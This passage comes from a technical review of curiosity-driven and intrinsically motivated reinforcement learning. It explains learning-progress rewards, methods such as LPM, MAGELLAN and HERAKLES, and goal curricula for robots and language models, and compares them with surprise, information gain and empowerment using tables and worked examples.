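Each run took up to a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of the dog's actions, trained a simulation on them, and ran the experiment 200 times in the simulation. The dog had a period of regular successful biting in every run and of regular successful bashing in 78%. It went through the full sequence, from looking to aimless and then well-aimed biting and bashing, in 34% of runs. In most runs, aimless attempts came before well-aimed ones, and biting came before bashing. But some runs reversed this order, and in one, well-aimed bashing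 came before any other focused activity. Oudeyer and colleagues compare this mixture of regularity and variation to that in infants, some of whom crawl before they sit.

The order depends partly on how the researchers designed the movements. Looking involves two numbers, biting three and bashing four, so there is less to learn about looking. A robot with differently designed movements might go through different stages. The playground experiment also compared IAC only with random action, so it doesn't show whether a novelty bonus or a reward for information gain would have produced a similar sequence.

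Baranes and Oudeyer (2009), in *R-IAC*, acknowledge that the original IAC algorithm was not optimised for learning quickly. One weakness was that it split regions where outcomes changed most, even if learning progress was the same on both sides. R-IAC splits each region so that the difference in learning progress between the two sides is largest. It also keeps the old, larger regions in use alongside the new ones, and chooses among regions with probabilities based on their progress instead of always taking the best. Some of its actions target the largest prediction errors. They report that R-IAC learned far better than IAC when only a small part of the robot's possible experience was learnable but not trivial.

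### Measuring progress with neural networks

The robot dog's sensors and motors produced eight numbers at each step. A camera image contains thousands, and splitting regions by the value of one pixel at a time would not group similar scenes together. Most agents that learn from images use a single neural network to predict everything, without regions or separate lists of errors. To measure progress, such an agent needs an estimate of how well an earlier version of the network would have predicted in the present situation.

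The agent could keep a copy of its earlier network and run both the earlier and current versions on each new observation. But the difference between their prediction errors on a single observation depends partly on chance. The current version may happen to do worse on an observation that did improve the agent's knowledge, which makes the reward negative when it should be positive.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs*, which draws on evidence that people monitor their own progress, proposes a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It uses two networks. The first, the dynamics model, predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The second, the error model, predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. Training goes like this:

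1. After each action, the agent records the observation, the action and the logarithm of the dynamics model's squared error.
2. At regular intervals, it trains the dynamics model on the observations collected so far.
3. At the same time, it trains the error model on the recorded errors, which all come from before this update.
4. Until the next update, the reward for each action is the error that the error model predicts minus the error that the dynamics model makes:

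$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}_t$$

Here $g$ is the error model, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action, and $\mathrm{MSE}_t$ is the dynamics model's mean squared error on the next observation.

If an update cuts the error at a doorway from 0.04 to 0.01, the reward is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. In front of static, the error is 0.08 both before and after the update, so the reward is zero on average. Because of the logarithm, the reward depends only on the ratio of the two errors. A drop from 0.0004 to 0.0001 also earns 1.39, so the agent can earn as much by perfecting what it already knows well as by learning something new.

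*Beyond Noisy-TVs* also relates the reward to information gain. The proof assumes that noise follows a bell curve and simplifies how the probability of the data depends on the error. Under these assumptions, the reward is at least a fixed fraction of the information gain, and it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The paper calls this relationship monotone, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee that a situation with a larger reward is more informative.

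### How the method performs under noise

The simplest test used pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture again, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for the two were similar from the start, and both fell to zero after about 150 steps. A method that estimates the noise and subtracts it from the prediction error took about 400 steps, and until then it rewarded the random pictures differently. A third method, which rewards observations unlike those seen before, kept rewarding the random pictures more.

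The agents explored a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, seeing only colour images and having no task. One version of the maze had a wall covered in random, constantly changing pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. LPM visited the most places in both, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 over ten runs. In the maze without noise it reached about 1,269, just behind the best method's 1,276.

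The drawback of robustness was clearer in MountainCar, a standard problem in which an agent must drive an underpowered car out of a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random readings.

| What the method rewards | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
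|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error, for features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Distance between successive states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Distance from states already seen in the episode | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Error in imitating a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

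Four of the other six methods explored more than LPM without noise, but LPM came first when noise was added. Its lead over disagreement among models was only 6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, since each method had five runs and LPM's results had a standard deviation of nearly 15 points. Stronger evidence in its favor is that LPM dropped only slightly with noise, while two of the other methods fell by more than 50 points.

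LPM also did best on four of six Atari video games, where the agents received the game's score as well as the intrinsic reward. When random photographs appeared whenever the agent stood still, LPM's score in *Space Invaders* fell by 3.9%, while the method that had been best without this noise scored nothing. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random play almost never scores, LPM needed at most 20 million steps to start scoring well, while the other methods needed at least 40 million. Its intrinsic reward faded as the agent ran out of things to learn, then jumped when the agent entered a part of the game it had never seen.

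### When an in-context learner can supply the reward

All these methods have to keep retraining a network to find out whether it improves. Large sequence models, including language models, can also learn from examples in their input without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. If such a model could be used to measure progress, the agent would only need to compare the model's predictions with and without an observation in the input. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, worked out when this is possible.

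They assume a model $\rho$ that makes the best possible predictions from its input, and they judge each reward by how close its average comes to the information gain. Their main proposal asks how much the current observation $s_t$ helps the model predict everything that comes later:

$$r_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \Big[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'} \text{ with } s_t \text{ hidden})\Big]$$

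where $h_{t'}$ is the history up to step $t'$ and $T$ is the last step. Classic learning progress looks backwards instead. It asks how much better the model would predict $s_t$ itself after learning from it.

In the earlier example of a coin whose bias is completely unknown, both rewards are positive for the first toss, which gives 0.28 bits of information. If the toss lands heads, the model's probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so classic learning progress is $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.42 bits, which is too high. The forward-looking reward is too low, averaging 0.08 bits if only one more toss follows and 0.22 bits if ten follow, but it approaches 0.28 bits as the number of later tosses grows.

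Elmoznino and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the result of a trial depends only on the chosen action and on fixed unknown facts, as in many scientific experiments. The forward-looking reward never exceeds the information gain on average, and classic learning progress never falls below it. Their errors in estimating the information gain both shrink to zero, but the error of classic learning progress does so only as the information gain approaches zero. The forward-looking reward can be accurate from the first trial if enough trials follow.

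With a coin, the model can simply predict another toss, but in most environments what happens next also depends on the current state. Suppose a robot pushes a ball at the top of a slope and sees it roll to the bottom. To compute classic learning progress, the robot needs to know how well the model would now predict the same roll from the top. But the model's input now has the ball at the bottom, so the model can only predict what will happen from there.

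The forward-looking reward can still be computed in such environments, but it is biased. Knowing the ball's present position makes its next position easier to predict, even for someone who knows all the laws of motion, and the reward includes this improvement as if it were learning. The contrastive estimators of empowerment that used shuffled states had a similar flaw, since they included what the starting state alone could predict. Removing the bias would require comparing predictions after an infinitely long gap and over an infinitely long future.

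Elmoznino and colleagues also prove that no other formula avoids the problem. For any reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions, there is some environment, with randomness and with states that affect one another, where the reward's average differs from the information gain. To prove this, they construct two environments where the reward has the same average but the information gain differs. A biased reward might still lead to good exploration.

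Their experiments covered only the favourable case. In the first, an agent chose points at which to measure an unknown function, and the measurements were noisy in some squares of a checkerboard. Agents trained on either form of learning progress did as well as one trained directly on the test score, while an agent trained on surprise chose points in the noisy squares and did worse than random choice. The other two tests were the code-breaking game *Mastermind* and a puzzle about how potions change stones. Agents trained on surprise did well in both until the researchers added a source of random results, and then they did worse than random choice, while agents trained on either form of learning progress continued to do well.

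The proofs assume ideal predictions, which real models only approximate. In these experiments, the model learned from sequences of random actions and stayed fixed while the agent trained. As the agent gets better at choosing informative actions, its experience resembles the model's training data less. The predictions may then become less accurate, and the agent can't tell from the reward alone whether it has found something to learn or a weakness in the model.

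## Choosing goals by progress in competence

A robot throwing balls at a basket may learn to predict exactly where each throw will land while still missing nine times out of ten. Its prediction error then stops falling, so a reward for predicting better gives it no reason to keep practising. An autotelic agent, which sets its own goals and learns to reach them, instead picks a goal such as getting the ball into the basket, tries it, and records whether it succeeded. It returns to the goals where it is making competence progress, meaning that its success rate is changing.

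The agent usually uses competence progress only to choose which goals to practise. While attempting a goal, it gets an ordinary reward, typically 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ takes the goal $g$ as an extra input, much as a skill's policy takes a label.

### A bandit over goals

Choosing goals is a bandit problem for an autotelic agent. In a bandit problem, a gambler must divide a limited number of coins between slot machines that have paid well and others that may pay better. Each goal corresponds to a machine, and progress corresponds to the payout. The amount of progress available from each goal changes as the agent learns, because it makes no further progress on a goal it has mastered.

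Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, describe a simple version, which they use for comparison with their own method:

1. With probability $\varepsilon$, pick a goal at random. Otherwise, pick one with a probability proportional to its progress.
2. Try the goal for a limited number of steps and record 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. Train the policy on the attempt.
4. Add the result to the goal's own list, which holds its last 100 attempts.
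5. Set the goal's progress to the difference between its success rates in the newer and older halves of the list, ignoring the sign.

With $\hat c_{\text{new}}$ and $\hat c_{\text{old}}$ as the two success rates and $G$ as the set of goals, the probability of picking a goal is

$$P(g) = \frac{\varepsilon}{|G|} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|\hat c_{\text{new}}(g) - \hat c_{\text{old}}(g)|}{\sum_{g'} |\hat c_{\text{new}}(g') - \hat c_{\text{old}}(g')|}$$

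$\varepsilon$ starts at 1, so every choice is random, and then falls to 0.2. The remaining random choices matter because the agent updates a goal's list only when it tries that goal, and the skills it loses are mostly ones it has stopped practising. Without occasional random attempts, it wouldn't detect the loss.

### Five goals and three scores

Researchers disagree about whether a falling success rate should count as progress. Some prefer goals of intermediate difficulty, which the agent reaches some of the time, and don't measure progress. One way to score goals by difficulty is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's current success rate on the goal. The score is highest at a success rate of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

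The table shows the three scores for five goals. The percentages in brackets show how an agent would divide its practice if it chose goals in proportion to each score, treated negative scores as zero and made no random choices.

| Goal | Success rate, earlier → now | Signed progress | Absolute progress | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 95% → 95% | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0.05 (6%) |
| Impossible | 0% → 0% | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
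| Improving | 10% → 30% | +0.20 (100%) | 0.20 (50%) | 0.21 (28%) |
| Pure chance | 50% → 50% | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0.25 (33%) |
| Forgotten | 80% → 60% | −0.20 (0%) | 0.20 (50%) | 0.24 (32%) |

An agent that chooses goals by signed progress practices only the goal it is getting better at, while one that uses absolute progress also practices the goal it is forgetting. An agent that favors intermediate difficulty has a version of the noisy-TV problem: it practices most the goal that depends on pure chance, such as calling a coin toss, even though practice can't improve its success rate.

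Intermediate difficulty and progress do agree for one kind of learner. If success follows an S-shaped logistic curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, it rises at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p(1-p)$$

where $k$ sets the speed of learning. The score is then proportional to progress. But if success rises fastest at the very start and then levels off, as in $p = 1 - e^{-kt}$, the rate is $k(1-p)$, which is highest for goals the agent has never reached. *The Curious U* (2025) makes the general point that learning progress favours intermediate difficulty only for some learning curves.

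The agent also has to estimate its success rates from a limited number of attempts. With 50 attempts in each half of the list, the two rates for a coin-toss goal will differ by about 8 percentage points on average, purely by chance. Absolute progress ignores the sign of the difference, so increases and decreases don't cancel out, and the goal keeps an average score of about 0.08 when it should score zero. Using 200 attempts in each half would cut this to 0.04, but the agent would take longer to notice real changes.

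### Whether getting worse should count

In a 2024 review of curiosity research, Poli and colleagues defined learning progress as the change in prediction error over time, so that an agent avoids activities whose errors are growing. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) object that errors grow precisely when an agent should go back and explore, such as after the task changes or when the agent starts to forget it. They recommend using the absolute value of learning progress, so that a drop in performance attracts the agent as much as a rise.

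They also cite evidence from people. In one experiment, the share of exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task, then slowly returned to 5%. Surprise-based curiosity would also produce this burst, so the result doesn't single out absolute progress. A study of people doing sums of varying difficulty gives more direct evidence. It compared the two formulas, and absolute progress explained both behaviour and changes in pupil size significantly better. Chartouny and colleagues accept that learning progress has no standard formula and call for experiments comparing the many versions on the same task.

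For machines, separating past progress from future progress resolves much of the disagreement. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, point out that an agent choosing a goal needs to estimate how much it would improve by practising that goal next. It can't observe this, so it uses its recent record as a forecast. A success rate that fell from 80% to 60% is a loss, but it is also evidence that practice would help, since the agent has reached 80% before. The forecast can be wrong, for example if a robot's success rate fell because a motor broke. Choosing goals by absolute progress will then return the robot to a goal it can no longer reach, but only until its success rate settles at the lower level and the score returns to zero.

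Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, makes a case for keeping the sign, though for a slightly different quantity. An agent estimates how much reward it will collect if it pursues a goal, and Gershman proposes that it choose goals by how far the true value exceeds this estimate:

$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

Here $V_g(s)$ is the reward the agent can expect from state $s$ when it pursues goal $g$, and $\hat V_g(s)$ is its own estimate. Once the agent has reached a goal and learned its value, the two are equal and the agent is no longer drawn to that goal. If the agent expects to succeed 80% of the time but would actually succeed 60% of the time, the difference is negative and the agent chooses another goal. Gershman argues that an agent drawn to errors of either sign could spend much of its time in states that are worse than it expected. This is a good reason to keep the sign for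 a robot that could damage itself, but a weaker one in a simulator, where a failed attempt only wastes time. Gershman has not yet turned the proposal into a practical algorithm.

### Keeping records for thousands of goals

The bandit needs many attempts at each goal before its success rates are reliable. Early goal-exploring robots avoided this difficulty because each goal was just a few numbers, such as the position a hand should reach, so they could divide the goals into regions and keep one record per region. Gaven and colleagues note that this approach has let physical robots learn to use tools in a few dozen hours.

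Later systems handled larger sets of goals in different ways. CURIOUS (2019) used groups of goals defined by its designers and tracked absolute progress for each group. ALP-GMM (2020) found its own regions in a continuous space of tasks, but this works only when a few numbers describe each task. A 2021 curriculum for the video game *Minecraft* regularly retested the agent on every goal. Retesting is the most accurate method, because practising one goal often changes an agent's success at others, and these changes can't be detected from the agent's own attempts. But with 25,000 goals, testing each one once after every 1,000 training episodes would take 25 test episodes for each training episode.

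### MAGELLAN: predicting progress on untried goals

Gaven and colleagues' method, MAGELLAN, replaces the separate records with a network that predicts the agent's success at any goal written in words. The agent is a small language model, Flan-T5, with 248 million parameters. A second version of the same model encodes a description of the goal and the scene, and a small network turns that encoding into an estimated probability of success, $C_\theta(g)$.

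MAGELLAN trains this estimate on the outcomes of the last 5,000 episodes, giving more weight to recent ones. If $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it minimises the average of

$$-\,r \log C_\theta(g) - (1-r)\log\big(1 - C_\theta(g)\big)$$

which penalises confident wrong predictions most. MAGELLAN also keeps copies of the estimator from its last 100 updates. To measure progress on a goal, it asks the newest and oldest copies for their estimates and takes the absolute difference:

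$$\mathrm{ALP}(g) = \big|C_{\theta_{\text{new}}}(g) - C_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(g)\big|$$

The agent then chooses goals with the bandit rule above. Suppose it has just learned to grow carrots. Training on those successes also raises the estimate for tomatoes, because the model represents the two goals similarly. If the oldest copy estimates a 10% chance of success for tomatoes and the newest estimates 45%, the agent records 35 percentage points of progress on a goal it has never tried.

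Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text-based world they designed for the purpose. It contains 25 things: water and six each of furniture items, plants, herbivores and carnivores. Each goal combines an instruction, "grasp" or "grow", with one of these things to apply it to and a scene of four things. There are $2 \times 25^5$, or about 19.5 million, possible goals.

To grow a carnivore, the agent must first water a seed to get a plant, then give the plant to a baby herbivore, and then give the grown herbivore to a baby carnivore. Grasping something takes at least two actions, and growing a lion takes ten. Of the 25,000 goals sampled for the main test, 80% were impossible, for instance because the scene contained no water. Another 16% involved grasping, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore, so an agent choosing at random would try a possible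 carnivore goal about once in a thousand episodes.

Four agents each trained for 500,000 episodes, with eight random seeds per method. One chose goals at random, one kept a separate record for each goal, one used MAGELLAN, and one kept a record for each of five groups that the researchers defined, including a group for all the impossible goals. Of the three agents without these groups, only the one using MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in all four categories of possible goals. The agent with the groups learned faster than MAGELLAN because its random choices were spread evenly over the groups and so rarely landed on an impossible goal. In most real settings, nobody could list all the impossible goals in advance.

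For goals the agents had never practised, the researchers compared each method's estimated success rate with the agent's actual one. The table gives the average error, where 1 would mean that every prediction was completely wrong.

| Unseen goals | MAGELLAN | Separate record per goal | Researchers' groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp something | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
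| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

An agent that keeps a separate record for each goal has no data on a new goal, so it assumes that it will fail. Its predictions for carnivores were perfect only because it never learned to grow one. MAGELLAN's predictions were almost as accurate as those based on the researchers' goal groups, but both overestimated how well the agent would do on new carnivore goals.

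In another test, the researchers replaced all the goals with new ones partway through training. If this happened while the agent was learning about carnivores, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar and kept practising them, while the agent with separate records had to start again. If the agent was making no progress on any goal at the time, MAGELLAN had nothing to generalise from, and the agent with the researchers' groups was quicker to find new goals to learn.

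MAGELLAN's predictions depended on adapting the language model. With the model's original representations frozen, agents got no further than growing plants. After training, its representations grouped impossible goals by what was missing from the scene, such as water or a plant. Little-Zoo suits this kind of generalisation because goals with similar wording usually need similar actions. The results are less informative about worlds where similarly worded goals differ greatly in difficulty.

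### HERAKLES: using mastered goals as actions

Learning each goal from scratch gets harder as goals require longer sequences of actions, even when the agent chooses its goals well. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) combines MAGELLAN's goal selection with a way to build new skills out of old ones. Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, chooses a series of smaller goals that lead to the larger one, and a network with 2 million parameters carries them out. When they succeed, the small network trains on the whole sequence of actions so that it can later reach the larger goal directly. The language model can then use that goal as a single step.

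HERAKLES estimates the small network's chance of reaching each goal in the same way as MAGELLAN, from the language model's representation of the goal and the current situation. A goal with an estimated success rate of 70% appears among the language model's options 70% of the time. Every goal also has a small minimum chance of appearing, so that a low estimate doesn't stop the network from ever practising it.

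Carta and colleagues tested HERAKLES on 17 goals in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. After 250,000 steps, HERAKLES collected one piece of wood in 92% of attempts and four pieces, a goal it had never practised, in 91%. A language model that chose every basic action itself collected one piece in 80% of attempts and four in 7%. But the same language model made a wooden pickaxe, one of the practised goals, 75% of the time, against 47% for HERAKLES. All the agents used MAGELLAN to choose goals, so these results concern the reuse of skills and don't show how much MAGELLAN contributed.

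### When progress is the wrong guide

Pappalardo and colleagues show that always practising the goal with the most expected progress is the best strategy if every goal matters equally, practising one goal doesn't affect success at the others, and practice now doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. It is not the best strategy in general, and the last two conditions rarely hold for real learners. Practising an easy goal often makes a harder one possible, which is the main reason for having a curriculum.

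Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a larger game in the style of Crafter. When all the goals counted equally, choosing goals by absolute progress led to higher success than choosing them at random or choosing those of intermediate difficulty. In a second test, only one goal counted, such as collecting 64 pieces of wood, but the agent could practise the other 255. The absolute-progress method now measured progress on the target alone. An agent that hasn't yet reached the target has made no progress on it, so the method chose among the other goals at random.

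Their own method uses a language model to predict, before training starts, which goals are likely to help with which others. It then gives extra weight to progress on goals that lead towards the target, and assigns some practice to goals the agent seems ready for. On the wood task, the agent practised collecting smaller amounts first. The table shows success rates after about 1.5 billion steps, averaged over five seeds.

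| Target goal | Absolute progress | With the language model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

Agents that practised only the target failed completely at all three. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the two methods in the table ended up about equal, though the advice made learning faster. The advice also helped less when success was measured across all 256 goals. It raised average success from 25.5% to 31.3% for an agent that could use learned behaviours as subroutines, but made almost no difference by the end for an agent limited to basic actions.

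### Choosing training problems for language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning face a similar choice, with a bank of problems in place of goals. In a common method, the model answers each problem several times and learns from the difference between each answer's score and the group's average. This difference is called the advantage. If every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, there is nothing to learn from. Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Curator*, show that when answers are simply right or wrong, the average size of the advantage, after the usual rescaling, is

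$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of right answers. This is highest at 50%, so choosing problems by the size of the advantage amounts to choosing intermediate difficulty. Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, also favours problems that the model solves some of the time, and periodically retests problems it always solves or always fails, in case it has forgotten the first kind or become able to learn the second.

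Gu and colleagues come closer to learning progress by measuring how much the model improves on each problem. After an update, they check whether the new model is more likely than the old one to give the answers that scored well:

$$\hat A(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_j \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j \mid x)}\,A(y_j \mid x)$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the old model's answers to problem $x$ and $A$ is the advantage of each. Suppose two of four answers are right, so the right answers have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. If the update makes the right answers 1.2 times as likely and the wrong ones 0.8 times as likely, the result is 0.1, matching a rise in success from 50% to 60%. A second, smaller language model learns to predict which problems will give the largest improvement. Like MAGELLAN, it can therefore make predictions for problems that the main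 model hasn't tried.

The formula reuses the answers the model has just trained on. If the model became more likely to repeat an answer that was right by luck, that would also count as improvement, so the measure doesn't fully remove the problem with pure chance.

Gu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several kinds of problem and reported each method's best score within the first 100 training steps.

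| Test | Random choice | Success near 50% | Size of advantage | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7% | 57.2% | 58.9% | 62.1% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 37.6% |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.7% | 26.4% | 27.9% | 36.4% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 83.0% | 79.8% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 30.0% |

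Choosing by improvement gave the best result on four of the five tests, with the clearest lead on ARC-1D. Its lead on AIME was only two problems out of 30, and random choice did best on MATH500. The comparison also uses each method's best score, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. Choosing by improvement added about 9% to training time.

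## How the two objectives differ from curiosity

Suppose an agent is in a room with four things to look at or use:

- A screen shows one of four symbols at random every time the agent looks. The agent already knows that the symbols are equally likely.
- A dial has eight settings and a display that shows the current one. The agent knows exactly how it works.
- A film plays in a loop that the agent cannot affect. Each frame is one of sixteen pictures, and before the first showing the agent has no idea which will come next. It remembers every frame after one viewing.
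- A blank wall never changes.

The table gives the average reward in bits for each look or action, during the film's first showing and after it. Surprise here is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the agent gave to what it then saw, rather than squared error, which can't be compared with the other rewards in bits. Empowerment has a horizon of one step.

| | Surprise | Information gain | Learning progress | Empowerment |
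|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Dial | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 3 |
| Film | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Wall | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

A surprise-seeking agent watches the film once, then watches the screen indefinitely. An agent that seeks information gain or learning progress also watches the film, after which nothing in the room rewards it. An empowerment-seeking agent goes straight to the dial and never watches the film.

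### Noise, control and what happens when learning ends

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that average surprise is the sum of information gain and noise:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 p(s_t \mid h_t)] = I(s_t;\theta \mid h_t) + H(s_t \mid h_t, \theta)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history and $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the world. The film's 4 bits are all information gain, and the screen's 2 bits are all noise. Learning removes only the information gain, which is why the noisy-TV problem arises.

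Noise raises prediction error but lowers empowerment. Belikov points out that prediction error measures the unpredictability that remains once the agent knows its state and action, and empowerment subtracts it. Suppose a fault makes the dial jump to a random setting half the time. The average surprise from using it rises from 0 to 2.22 bits, while the empowerment it provides falls from 3 bits to 0.78.

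Information gain and empowerment are both mutual information with the next observation. Information gain measures how much the agent can learn about the world from that observation, while empowerment measures how much can be inferred from it about the agent's own actions. An agent therefore needs different things to compute each one.

| Reward | What the agent needs | Once it knows the world | Noise it can't learn | Control |
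|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | A prediction and the actual observation | Falls to the level of the noise | Earns reward | Earns nothing |
| Information gain | Beliefs about how the world might work | Falls to zero | Earns nothing | Earns nothing |
| Learning progress | Its errors before and after learning | Falls to zero | Earns nothing on average | Earns nothing, unless the errors are failures to reach goals |
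| Empowerment | The likely results of every action it could take | Stays | Lowers the reward if it disturbs the results | Earns reward |

Information gain falls to zero only if it concerns facts that stay the same. In Belikov's example, an agent knows everything about how a fair die behaves, but each throw still gives it 2.58 bits of information about which face is up. An agent that counts this as information gain can keep throwing the die forever.

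Learning progress can also reach zero too early if the world keeps changing. Suppose the film's pictures change gradually, so that the agent has to keep learning just to stop its error from rising. It then makes no measurable progress even though it is learning. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) reports that rewards that require improvement can lead to worse behaviour in such tracking problems. An alternative is to reward the amount of learning, measured by how much the agent's model or beliefs change.

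Even in a world without noise, a novelty bonus differs from empowerment. It rewards variety over the agent's whole experience, while empowerment measures the variety of outcomes the agent can bring about from one place. If an agent walks up and down a corridor of 64 rooms and spends equal time in each, the distribution of rooms it visits has an entropy of 6 bits. But from any one room it can only go forwards or back, so its one-step empowerment is at most 1 bit.

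### Why learning progress is close to information gain

In its most general form, learning progress is the change in an agent's beliefs about how the world works. Belikov writes it as

$$\mathrm{LP} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid D, o)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid D)\big)$$

where $D$ is the data so far and $o$ is the new observation. Averaging this over all the observations the agent might make, each weighted by its probability, gives information gain. On this definition, the only difference is that an agent forecasts its information gain before it looks and measures its learning progress afterwards.

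Most agents don't keep a full set of beliefs, so they measure how much their predictions improve. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows how this relates to surprise. It starts from the gap between the true probabilities $P$ and the model's probabilities $P_\phi$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_\phi) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\log P(s' \mid s,a) - \log P_\phi(s' \mid s,a)\big]$$

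The agent doesn't know $P$. Dropping the first term leaves surprise, while replacing $P$ with a later version of the agent's own model gives learning progress. At the screen, the true and predicted probabilities are both one quarter, so the gap is zero. Learning progress is also zero, but surprise is 2 bits. Dropping the term causes little error when outcomes are nearly certain, which may be why surprise still did well in the paper's experiments on control tasks.

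Prediction improvement depends on how the agent learns, whereas information gain assumes an ideal learner. Suppose a slower agent needs three viewings to learn a frame of the film, and its surprise falls from 4 bits to 2, then to 1, then to 0. It makes 2 bits of progress at the first viewing and 1 bit at each of the next two, for the same 4-bit total as the ideal learner. Its surprise adds up to 7 bits, because a frame it has only partly learned still surprises it at the next viewing.

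### Why an agent must explore before it can estimate its empowerment

The agent in the room already understood the dial. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs. An agent that has never touched the dial might expect each of the eight readings to be equally likely whatever it does. The dial's objective empowerment is 3 bits, but its subjective empowerment is zero, so the agent has no reason to approach it.

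Suppose the agent turns the dial once by accident and learns what one setting does, but knows nothing about the other seven. Its subjective empowerment rises to 0.72 bits. A light switch that it already understands offers 1 bit, so an agent that follows only its current estimates would go back to the switch and never discover what the dial can do.

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu observed this lack of exploration in a grid world in *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025). The grid contained walls, slippery ice, and lava that ended the episode. The agent could step forwards or turn left or right, and started in a corner room with a narrow exit. It had to learn the effects of its actions by counting their outcomes. In five runs of 10,000 steps each, the agent that sought information gain discovered the most states but often died, because it kept testing the ice and sliding into lava. The empowerment-seeking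 agent stayed where it started and never died. Adding the two rewards together gave the best ratio of discoveries to deaths.

The short horizon was also part of the problem. Mantiuk and colleagues measured empowerment over a single step, and with three actions it can't exceed $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The agent already had that much at the start, even when facing a wall, because staying put is a different outcome from turning left or right, so even perfect knowledge of the grid would not have given it a reason to leave. A longer horizon could have made the open areas more attractive.

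Another agent learned its own model of the grid from images. When it sought empowerment, it explored its whole first room but still didn't get through the exit. In a second test, agents trained without a task and then faced a related one. Seeking novelty and information gain prepared them better for predictable worlds, while seeking empowerment prepared them better for worlds with random changes, where they had to keep moving to stay in control.

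Information gain did badly in one of the random worlds because the agent kept watching walls that moved unpredictably. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that, in practice, information gain often fails to separate learnable from unlearnable uncertainty. But their image-based agent measured how much each observation changed its estimate of the current state, and an agent can keep gaining that kind of information forever by watching repeated rolls of a die. The result is therefore weaker evidence against rewarding information about the world's fixed rules.

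### Lifting objects with a robot arm

In *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran into the same difficulty with simulated robot arms. An arm that moves at random spends most of its time in empty space, where its actions have no effect on the object it should lift. Nearly all its early experience therefore has zero empowerment, and a network trained on that experience can't learn to estimate any other value.

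To solve this, they first based most of the intrinsic reward on surprise, measured as errors in predicting the object's movements, which led the arm to touch the object. They then shifted the weight towards empowerment as the estimates improved. They measured empowerment over one step, under the arm's current policy, and counted only effects on the object, because the arm could otherwise have earned the reward by moving without affecting the object.

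Surprise and empowerment should lead an agent to handle objects differently. Knocking a box off a table produces a lot of surprise because the results are hard to predict, while pushing or lifting the box has predictable results and gives the agent more control.

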